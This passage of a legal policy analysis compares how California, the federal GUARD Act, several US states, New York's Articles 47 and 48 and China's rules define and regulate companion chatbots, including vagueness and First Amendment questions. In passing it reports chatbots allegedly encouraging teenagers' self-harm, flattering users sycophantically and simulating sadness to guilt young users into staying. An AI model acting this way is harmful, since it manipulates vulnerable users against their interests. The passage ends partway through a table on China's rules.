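California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that have a natural language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It lists two ways of meeting those needs: "exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

California's definition depends mainly on capability, though it also mentions behaviors such as giving responses and exhibiting features. Nearly every modern chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, so those words exclude very little. The important words are "capable" and "able", because a chatbot that would act as a friend if asked can meet the test even if nobody ever asks. The general-purpose assistant and the virtual-partner app in the earlier example would therefore get the same result under this definition.

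In *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen contrasts SB 243 with the EU AI Act's intended-purpose approach and concludes that the California law presumably aims to cover most general-purpose language models.

The rest of the sentence is less clear. The two features follow the words "including by," so they could be either requirements or examples. "Multiple interactions" is also ambiguous. In November 2025 ZwillGen thought it was enough for a chatbot to handle several turns of conversation, but Eichen and Leong, writing for the same firm in *Adam's Law* (2026), describe the test as requiring the ability to recall a user's past interactions. A chatbot that forgets everything when the window closes would be covered only on the first reading. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), also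 questions whether a customer's repeated contacts with a chatbot amount to a "sustained" relationship.

SB 243 doesn't define "social needs" either. A cheerful cooking assistant may meet a lonely person's social needs, and the law refers to the needs of "a user", not of most users.

These uncertainties have mattered more since September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It keeps SB 243's definition but imposes much heavier duties on operators. SB 243 mainly required notices and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, an operator will have to determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. According to Eichen and Leong, an operator that admits children must also assess risks before release, turn off persistent memory by default and undergo independent audits.

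Two California Assembly committees described companion chatbots differently while considering this bill. In June 2026, the Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described them by purpose, as AI systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate relationships and fulfill social needs. Two weeks later, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) included general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini among the systems that can qualify. The statutory wording fits the second description better, because the main definition doesn't mention marketing or design.

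### The two versions of the federal GUARD Act

In October 2025, a group of US senators led by Josh Hawley introduced the *GUARD Act*, a federal bill on chatbots. Its original text defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated personal or emotional contact, friendship, or therapy.

This was a purpose test, and it was very easy to meet. "Encourage" suggests that the company wants users to treat the chatbot as a friend, but "facilitate" only means making that easier, which a designer arguably does by giving a chatbot a friendly voice.

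The version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026 drops "designed" altogether. A chatbot is now a companion if it does at least one of the following "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction":

- It "exhibits persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment directed toward the user".
- It "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user".
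- It "presents at least one persistent identity, persona, or character" and also "holds itself out" as sentient, as a fictional character or as a social entity.

All of these clauses describe behavior. The company's intentions and marketing no longer determine whether a system is covered, and an official could apply the test using only transcripts. This definition is the most behavioral of those compared here, though the bill doesn't specify how long a response or persona must last to be "persistent", or how many conversations must show the behavior.

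The second alternative depends partly on what the user does. Suppose one person asks an assistant for recipes and another tells it about a divorce. Only the second conversation contains an emotional disclosure, and the assistant did nothing to invite it. The opening phrase limits the effect somewhat, because the chatbot must also respond in a way that simulates an emotional interaction, but a few sympathetic sentences might be enough. The surest way for a company to stay outside this clause would be to make its chatbot answer distressed people coldly, which nobody drafting a child safety bill is likely to have wanted.

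The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the narrower wording because the earlier bill could have applied to nearly every AI chatbot or search tool. It still objects that a customer service chatbot could count as an AI companion if it recognizes a customer's frustration and responds with empathy. The bill excludes chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, so this objection is strongest for customer service bots that can also discuss other topics.

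The definition of a companion also matters more in the new version. The original version required every chatbot operator to verify its users' ages, and used the definition to determine which chatbots minors could not use at all. EFF describes the revised age checks as a requirement for companies that offer AI companions, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation. A company that misclassifies its chatbot therefore risks more than before.

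The GUARD Act is still a bill. Its last recorded official step was on May 11, 2026, when it was placed on the Senate calendar after the committee reported it. In August, a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that they would clash with a package the House had already passed.

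### Laws that cover any simulated conversation

Tobey and colleagues write that five states, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have a much wider scope, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. This definition is behavioral, but every chatbot meets it in nearly every conversation. It doesn't require memory, affection or a lasting relationship, so it describes a type of interface more than a kind of conduct.

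At least two of the laws use the word "primarily" to limit which systems they cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes a system open to the general public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has the same phrase. "Primarily" should exclude a photo editor with a small help window. Its effect on a coding assistant is less obvious, because the product works almost entirely through conversation but people use it to get working software.

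The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* describes the covered products as "designed primarily to simulate human conversation". This wording turns a behavioral clause into a purpose clause, which would help the maker of the coding assistant, but the enacted definition doesn't contain the word "designed".

### Connecticut and foreseeable capability

Legal commentators disagree about what Connecticut's definition says. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes a two-part test, under which an AI companion communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation and interaction. Tobey and colleagues drew on the firm's earlier work, so their survey doesn't independently confirm this reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and the National Law Review instead describe systems that provide adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over time.

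The first version is a behavioral test that covers almost any chatbot. The second resembles California's but omits the clause on social needs, and it depends on the capability to sustain a relationship. A chatbot without memory would meet the first version but might not meet the second. Connecticut enacted the law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, and an operator would have to check the enacted text to determine whether it covers such a chatbot.

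Connecticut also bars operators from offering minors a chatbot already covered by its law if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues report that the list of these interactions is broader than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

A test based on capability alone would cover a harmful reply that appears only after a bizarre prompt. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" should exclude capabilities that a sensible operator could not have anticipated, but it doesn't require the harmful reply to be likely. Operators know that teenagers will try to get around a chatbot's refusals and can foresee that some will succeed.

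A similar 2025 bill in California, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors. Connecticut's rule raises the same concern, since a cautious operator may find it easier to exclude minors than to show that no listed harm was foreseeable.

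### How Colorado would decide what "designed" means

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the state's chatbot law in August 2026. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a chatbot is "accessible to the general public" if consumers can reach it directly through a product or service, whether or not they have to pay or sign up. The definition excludes internal workplace tools that consumers can't reach.

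The draft also lists evidence for deciding whether a chatbot is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". The phrase appears in an exemption for chat features inside other software, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* proposed. It does not appear in the state's main definition, so a stand-alone chatbot can fall under the law even if it was not designed this way. Whether the law covers a chat feature in a fitness app may depend on the phrase.

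The department would consider all the circumstances, including whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or backstory, and whether it can recall past conversations. It would also consider whether the company promoted or "failed to address" sycophantic behavior (flattering users and agreeing with them too easily) or outputs that simulate empathy and continually validate the user. The department would therefore infer the chatbot's purpose from its features, capabilities and behavior. A company that never meant to sell companionship could still have "designed" its chatbot for it by leaving a known tendency uncorrected. This is a sensible way to prove a purpose that a company denies, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "designed".

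The exemption also excludes features "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction". To apply this exclusion, the department would consider whether the operator tests its safeguards, whether they still work after model updates and whether it promptly fixes weaknesses. These factors concern how the company runs the product after launch, and the draft does not specify how much weight each carries. The wording may have changed since August. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for October 26.

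### One assistant under each test

A company might offer the public an assistant for general questions that remembers earlier conversations and has a warm tone. It responds kindly when users mention their feelings but never asks about feelings unprompted. The table shows how the laws' definitions would apply to this assistant, leaving aside exemptions, which could change some results.

| Test | Deciding words or idea | Kind of test | Does the assistant meet it? |
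|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Three acts joined by "and" | Purpose and behavior | No |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Capability | Probably |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | "designed to encourage or facilitate" | Purpose | Probably |
| GUARD Act, as reported | "emotional disclosures from the user" | Behavior | Depends on its users |
| Colorado and Idaho | "primarily simulates" conversation | Behavior | Probably |
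| Iowa and Nebraska, as surveyed | "simulates human conversation" | Behavior | Yes |
| Connecticut, DLA Piper's version | Simulates conversation | Behavior | Yes |
| Connecticut, narrower version | Can sustain a relationship | Capability | Probably |
| Connecticut's limit on offering it to minors | "reasonably foreseeable" capability | Capability | Possibly |
| Colorado's draft factors, if the assistant is a feature of another app | "designed to simulate emotional companionship" | Purpose, judged partly by behavior | Uncertain |

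The assistant falls outside New York's definition because it doesn't perform the second act. Its memory satisfies the first if the company uses it to personalize replies and keep people engaged, and weeks of conversation about a user's family problems may satisfy the third. Adding a daily question about the user's mood could satisfy the second and bring the assistant under the definition.

The missing question does not matter under California's law, which probably covers the assistant. The assistant can hold a friendly conversation and resume it the next day, and some users will find that this meets a social need. Coverage is uncertain because no clear line separates meeting a social need from being pleasant to use.

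The original GUARD Act would probably cover the assistant because the company chose to give it a warm tone and memory, both of which facilitate emotional interaction. The company could reply that it designed the product to answer questions, but that argument works better against the word "encourage" than against "facilitate".

Under the revised GUARD Act, the assistant's warmth alone shouldn't count as affection or attachment towards the user. The assistant may have a persistent name, but it doesn't meet the third alternative either, because it doesn't present itself as sentient, as a fictional character or as a social entity. It may still qualify as an AI companion if users make emotional disclosures and it responds sympathetically. The bill doesn't specify whether one such user would make the whole product an AI companion.

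The broad state definitions are simpler to apply. Iowa's and Nebraska's definitions, as worded in the survey, and Connecticut's, as worded by DLA Piper, require only that a system simulate conversation, which the assistant does. In Colorado and Idaho, the company could argue that the assistant primarily answers questions and only uses conversation to do so. This argument is weak for a product that people use mainly by chatting with it. The narrower version of Connecticut's definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship, which the assistant probably has because of its memory.

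Connecticut's rule on minors depends on facts missing from the example. A general-purpose assistant that discusses feelings might foreseeably start to offer something like therapy, and the company would need strong safeguards to argue otherwise. In Colorado, recall and personalized replies count towards finding that the assistant is designed for companionship, while the lack of an avatar or backstory counts against it. The result could depend on whether the assistant's warmth becomes constant validation and whether the company tries to prevent that.

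### Why legislators accept broad definitions

The table partly supports the objection that these laws cover ordinary assistants, because only New York's definition clearly excludes a product that few people would call a companion. By Schuett's criteria, the other definitions risk being over-inclusive, and several are also imprecise. EFF warns that smaller developers facing heavy fines under vague standards may block young users entirely or disable conversational features. Opponents of SB 1119 also objected to the cost of compliance, and the American Innovators Network, a startup group, argued that the burden would be disproportionate for small companies.

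California's privacy committee justified including general-purpose assistants by observing that many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. It also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". On this view, an assistant can serve as a companion whatever its company calls it, so a definition based on marketing would leave some companions out.

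The committee also listed eight cases in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence by teenagers and young adults. Two involved Character.AI, an app for talking to characters. The other six involved ChatGPT, including the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered those six.

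The list is weaker evidence about relative risk, because ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app. Some of the cases also have little to do with companionship. In the Finnish case, a student allegedly used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto and plan a school attack. A law on dangerous instructions would address that harm more directly than a law on simulated relationships.

The number of vulnerable users is a better argument for broad coverage. The committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. That means many vulnerable people talk to an assistant that wasn't sold as a companion, although the data doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused their condition. A test based on the share of conversations could exempt the assistant and leave all of these users unprotected. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's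 law, made a similarly general argument in The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*, saying that chatbots "operate under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user".

How broad a definition can reasonably be depends on the duties attached to it. A duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line adds little burden for operators of ordinary assistants, because it applies only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. SB 243 mostly imposed duties of this kind, so its broad definition did limited harm. Age checks and audits, however, cost money even if nobody treats the assistant as a friend. SB 1119 reduces this problem by placing most of its new duties only on operators that allow children to use their products, but the operator of a homework helper with memory may still face the same audits as a company that sells virtual friends.

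## New York's list of prohibited outputs and the objections to it

A legislature can also define a law's scope broadly and put the behavioral test in its prohibitions. New York did this in its second chatbot law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. The law adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) regulates any "covered AI companion", which it defines as a generative AI system with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Despite the name, a system can qualify without having memory or an emotional tone, or being sold as a companion. Some business and single-purpose tools are exempt, but almost any other modern chatbot qualifies. The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features"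 that operators may not provide to minors.

Under Article 47, the state's 2025 companion law, asking unprompted questions about emotions is one of the three acts that make a chatbot an AI companion, so an operator that removes those questions leaves the law's scope. Article 48 instead lists the same questions as an unsafe feature, so an operator that removes them complies with one prohibition but still has to comply with the other eleven. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, credits the Future of Privacy Forum with pointing out this overlap.

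Unlike a behavioral scope definition, this approach lets an operator know before launch that the law covers its chatbot, because coverage doesn't depend on an average over future conversations. The disadvantage is that the prohibitions alone must separate harmful conduct from harmless conduct. If they are too broad, the scope definition won't exempt the harmless conduct they cover.

The prohibitions also affect adults. An operator may provide the twelve features only if the user is not a minor and the operator has checked this with an approved method. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but this does little to help an operator that never checks ages, because the check is still required. An adult who declines the check therefore gets the version meant for children. An operator that removes all twelve features doesn't have to check anyone's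 age.

The signed law matches the bill's final version from June. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post written after the signing, reports that the Senate's page shows the same twelve features and lists the bill as chapter 368. It also cites a news report giving June 1, 2027 as the starting date, and warns that the governor's approval memo could change the date in the bill. News reports by Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, give January 1.

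### What the twelve features cover

**Claims to be human.** A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Read literally, this stops a chatbot from playing a detective in a story, even if the child asked for the story and knows a machine is writing it. Another clause bars features that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". A "capacity or tendency to deceive" is enough, so the state doesn't have to find a child who was fooled, and the law also protects "credulous and unthinking minors".

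**Relationship roles.** The chatbot may not claim or suggest any personal or professional relationship with the user, or present itself as an authority figure. A virtual girlfriend clearly breaks this rule. A chatbot that introduces itself as a student's tutor may break it too, since tutoring is a profession. The attorney general can issue regulations prohibiting other features that simulate companionship.

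New York's ban covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for one. If a child asks which of two books is better, "I prefer the first" violates the ban, while "many readers prefer the first" probably doesn't. The clause mainly regulates how the chatbot phrases its advice. The ban on emotional appeals targets a more troubling practice. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to keep them talking out of guilt.

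**Flattery.** Outputs may not "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law defines neither word.

The clause on unprompted emotional questions borrows from Article 47 but also covers "content regarding the user's emotions" that goes beyond a direct response. Brinsa's example is a study assistant that acknowledges an assignment is frustrating when the student never mentioned frustration.

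**Personal information.** The chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters if the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. If a student mentions a panic attack at 8 a.m. and asks for advice about an exam at 9 p.m., the chatbot can't take the panic attack into account, even if the student never closed the window. If the student closed the window and came back five minutes later, the ban might already apply, but the law doesn't define a session. The clause limits the use of such information but not its storage, although LaCasse reports that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health.

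Four clauses address dangerous content. Three cover outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; outputs that encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; and sexually explicit material. The fourth bars outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. This might cover a chatbot that skips its own crisis message to keep a conversation going. Because the fourth clause depends on guardrails the operator chose, it places few limits on a chatbot that has few guardrails.

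Article 48 reaches further than Article 47. The assistant from the earlier comparison, which has a warm tone and memory but never asks about feelings unprompted, falls outside Article 47. Under Article 48, its operator would have to stop it from using what a minor told it last week about family problems, and would probably have to change its tone.

### Whether one output is enough

A feature is unsafe if it produces one of the listed results "at any point" during an interaction. The operator therefore can't defend a flattering sentence by showing that the rest of the conversation was sensible. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

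The uncertainty comes from the words "design features". An operator could argue that a rare sentence it had trained the model to avoid is not a feature of the design. The state could reply that the operator designed a system that writes its own sentences, and that this one came from the system working normally. The state's reading gives full effect to "at any point" but leaves "design" with little meaning.

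The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and the method could make a large financial difference. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to New Yorkers who are minors or whose age the operator hasn't checked, and 99.999% of those replies contain no flattery. The other ten do. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a day if each flattering reply counts separately. A court could impose much less.

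California's SB 1119 is less strict. Brinsa notes that it generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, so an operator can defend itself by showing how it tests and corrects its chatbot. Article 48 has no such defense. A strict rule makes sense for encouraging suicide, because a single output can cause severe harm, but it is hard to justify for complimenting a user's math answer.

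### From "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion"

The bill went through three versions. The first, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), was introduced in January. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) dates the third to June 1. The Assembly passed that version unanimously four days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

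| Subject | January version | Second version | June version, signed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "Advanced chatbot" | "Advanced chatbot" | "Covered AI companion" |
| Calling itself "I", "my" or "me" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Playing a character | Barred for any character | Barred if the character is human, alive or has human emotions | Same as the second version |
| Flattery | Barred if the chatbot prioritizes it over the user's safety | Barred | Barred |
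| Promoting serious physical harm to others | Barred | Barred | Not listed |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | Removed | Removed |

The new name changed very little. The core of the definition, "ongoing, adaptive responses", is the same in all three versions, and the June version adds only that the term includes any AI companion under Article 47. An assistant covered in January is still covered unless a new exemption applies, though readers could easily conclude from the final title that the legislature had narrowed the bill to companion apps.

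Dropping the pronoun ban mattered far more than changing the character clause. Chatbots constantly refer to themselves as "I", so the January version would have made almost every existing product unlawful for minors until its operator retrained or filtered it. The revised character clause allows a chatbot to play an emotionless robot, but still not a friendly dragon, because the dragon counts as "alive".

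The New York State Senate's second version also widened the bill. The January version listed opinions, flattery and the use of old personal information under the heading "simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship with a user", so an operator could have argued that an opinion about a book simulates no relationship. The second version removed the heading, and each feature is now covered whether or not it simulates a relationship. It also dropped the safety condition from the flattery clause. With that condition, the clause would still have covered a chatbot that praises a teenager's discipline for skipping meals, but now it can also cover praise for an essay.

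The removal of harm to others from the list in June is harder to explain. Helping a 16-year-old plan an attack on classmates no longer, by itself, falls under any of the dangerous content clauses, while a chatbot that calls the same teenager's essay brilliant may violate the flattery clause. Other laws may cover the first case, but the omission is strange in a list of features unsafe for minors.

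The bill's treatment of developers changed along with its enforcement. The January version let injured users sue the model's developer as well as the operator, and presumed that a chatbot contributed to self-harm it had encouraged. The second version still named developers as responsible parties but removed the lawsuits in which naming them had an effect. The final law names only operators and the people who control their compliance, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

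### Breadth and known harms

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, opposed the first version of the bill. The legislature later met several of the group's demands by removing the pronoun ban, the private lawsuits and the liability of developers. The group's main objection still applies, because the definition covers homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants unless they fit an exemption. The group says these tools do not pose the dangers of companion chatbots.

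The council claims that the clause on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but that question doesn't ask about emotions. Its example of a tutor telling a student "I think you did a great job on that answer" is much better, because the sentence is framed as an opinion and could also count as flattery. The council also complains that a chatbot can be liable even if it discloses in every conversation that it is an AI. That is true of most of the clauses, but disclosure would not make encouragement of self-harm any safer.

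Supporters answer that children don't keep homework and personal problems apart. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill with the warning that "Companion chatbots are endangering our youth" (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*). *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet on the bill from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, makes a broader case. It argues that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots, which can cause the same types of harm, and that students who start with schoolwork and move to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. When the bill passed, the group's founder, James Steyer, described chatbots that turn from "a homework helper to a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach" (Common Sense Media, 2026).

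There is good evidence that many teenagers use chatbots in this way. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In a separate study by the research organization RAND, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. But Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, points out that the Common Sense Media survey measures use, not causation.

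The supporters' argument justifies covering general-purpose assistants better than it justifies every item on the list. The alleged harms involve encouragement of suicide, sexual conversations, isolation and simulated love. These harms are a much weaker reason to stop a chatbot from stating a preference for one book over another. Governor Hochul's press release had a similar emphasis. Bot Mutiny found that it summarized six groups of features and left out flattery, personal opinions and engagement.

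The memory clause may cause harm. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, which Brinsa retells, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The clause may bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. The chatbot could still mention the peanuts to everyone who asks about the candy bar, which would solve this case but not one involving a rare allergy or a medicine. An exception for safety warnings would fix the problem without letting a chatbot exploit what a child confided.

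### Where encouragement becomes flattery

Popular AI asks whether the flattery clause now makes "That's a smart question" unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum's example is "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which may be what a frightened child needs to hear after revealing abuse. That sentence also attributes a human emotion to the chatbot, so it could violate two clauses.

One could define flattery as praise that the facts don't support. A tutor could then praise a correct answer but not a poor one, and a regulator could check the praise against the work. This definition would leave out accurate praise that a company uses to keep children online. A definition based on the purpose of the praise would cover that case. The California State Assembly has considered a chatbot bill that defines "sycophantic" partly by the primary reason for validating a user's preferences. But purpose is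 hard to prove from a transcript. Article 48 contains neither definition, and the attorney general may have to choose one by regulation.

Until then, a cautious operator will probably suppress most praise to minors. That would be a small loss in a shopping assistant but a larger one in a reading app for struggling students.

### Are the terms too vague?

The vagueness doctrine bars laws that leave people guessing about what is prohibited. Courts apply it more strictly to laws that restrict speech, because speakers who are unsure of the limit tend to avoid lawful speech too. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down federal bans on showing minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. The Court objected that the terms were undefined and that adults could lose access to the same material.

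Critics of Article 48 can make both arguments. LaCasse and Levy quote Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". EFF similarly called the definitions in the original federal GUARD Act "imprecise and unconstitutionally overbroad". Article 48 has a lower maximum fine than that bill but gives operators many more terms to interpret.

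New York could answer that "flattery" is an ordinary word with clear central cases, and that its attorney general can clarify the rest before suing anyone. This is a reasonable defense of the law as a whole, but it is weaker when an operator is punished over a borderline compliment. The Business Council also thinks the attorney general's power to add features itself creates uncertainty.

Some clauses are broad but not especially vague. The ban on outputs framed as personal opinions, for example, plainly covers "I prefer the first book." An operator can understand that rule and still object on free speech grounds that the state has no good reason to forbid the sentence.

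### Does regulating outputs regulate speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts disagree about how far that protection extends to text that no person wrote. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's outputs and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the outputs were speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

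The ruling helps New York, whose law likewise refers to "design features", but its weight is limited because it was an early decision by a trial judge in a private lawsuit and doesn't bind courts in New York. AlgeriaTech reports that Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026, including one that matches this case, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

The design argument also fits some clauses better than others. An official could check whether a chatbot uses old health information by looking at how its memory works, but would have to read its outputs to find out whether it expresses opinions. The clause on opinions prohibits those outputs because of what they express. If outputs are speech, the clause restricts speech based on its content, and courts usually uphold such restrictions only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

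A state must meet this requirement even when it wants to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused violence. Surveys of how many teenagers use companions would face the same objection. New York has stronger evidence in the recorded conversations from some of the suicide cases, but that evidence supports the clauses on self-harm more than those on opinions.

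*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the federal bill would probably fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. Article 48 is milder in that it lets minors keep using chatbots, but it is more open to legal challenge because it lists what a chatbot may not express. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, raised First Amendment concerns about the law's vague language.

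Courts have recently been more willing to uphold age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages. *netchoice*, a critical series of posts by Masnick and Gellis on Techdirt, reports that a federal appeals court also ruled for Ohio in June 2026 on a law restricting minors' use of social media. The Texas decision concerned material that states may already keep from children, so it supports Article 48's clause on sexual content much more than its clause on flattery.

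A case about another New York law may affect Article 48 first. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that the technology trade group NetChoice has challenged the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds, under the First Amendment. Article 48 borrows its approved age checks from that act but has its own temporary rules for periods when the borrowed ones are not in effect. A NetChoice victory would therefore not automatically end age checks for chatbots, but it would give chatbot operators an argument to reuse.

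A court could strike down some of the bans and leave the rest in force, because Article 48 has a severability clause. The bans on sexual content, encouraging self-harm and deceiving children about the chatbot's nature are the most likely to survive, and the bans on opinions and flattery are the least likely. Without those last two, the law would be closer to the harms its supporters describe and would still cover the same chatbots.

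## How China defines emotional interaction

New York's Article 48 covers nearly every chatbot and relies on its prohibitions to single out harmful conduct. China's national rules for "anthropomorphic" (human-like) interactive services rely much more on their definition of scope, which depends on whether a service interacts with users emotionally. The Chinese rules also contain prohibitions, and some are narrower than New York's. For example, a provider may not cater to users so excessively that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships, which praise for a school essay would rarely do.

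The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules in December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other government departments on April 10, 2026, as Jiang reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). They took effect on July 15.

The Chinese government wants to promote these products as well as restrain them. A State Council plan calls for faster development of companion AI, and the measures encourage its use in caring for children and keeping elderly people company. But officials worry about addiction and self-harm. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article on the draft, Singer and Sheehan (2026) report that Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit against Character.AI. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*,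 the Xiamen University scholars Dong and Wang (2026) add a Chinese case from June 2025, when media reported that the chat app Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measures covered products and services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". The Chinese text, in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), didn't set a minimum duration, name any excluded products or explain what makes an interaction emotional.

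Lawyers noticed the problem within days. Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, pointed out that the definition ultimately rests on "emotional interaction", a term that might need further clarification. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called it more of a descriptive concept than a legal term. A virtual girlfriend clearly qualifies, but whether a language tutor does probably depends on its purpose, its design and the depth of its relationship with the user.

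Singer and Sheehan say the draft could have applied to nearly all chatbots. Almost any public chatbot communicates somewhat like a person, and most can interact emotionally if a user prompts them. This reading treats "engage in" as a test of capability. The draft also placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which it did not define. There would have been little reason for this separate category if the whole regulation had applied only to companions.

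Singer and Sheehan still doubted that the regulator wanted such a wide scope. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on such data, so applying the rule to every chatbot would have badly hurt them.

The final text changed the scope and some of the most demanding duties. The right-hand column of this table follows a law firm's full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

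| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction that brings a service into scope | Emotional | Continuing and emotional |
| Examples of such interaction | None | Emotional care, companionship and support |
| Named exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, research and similar services, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction |
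| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
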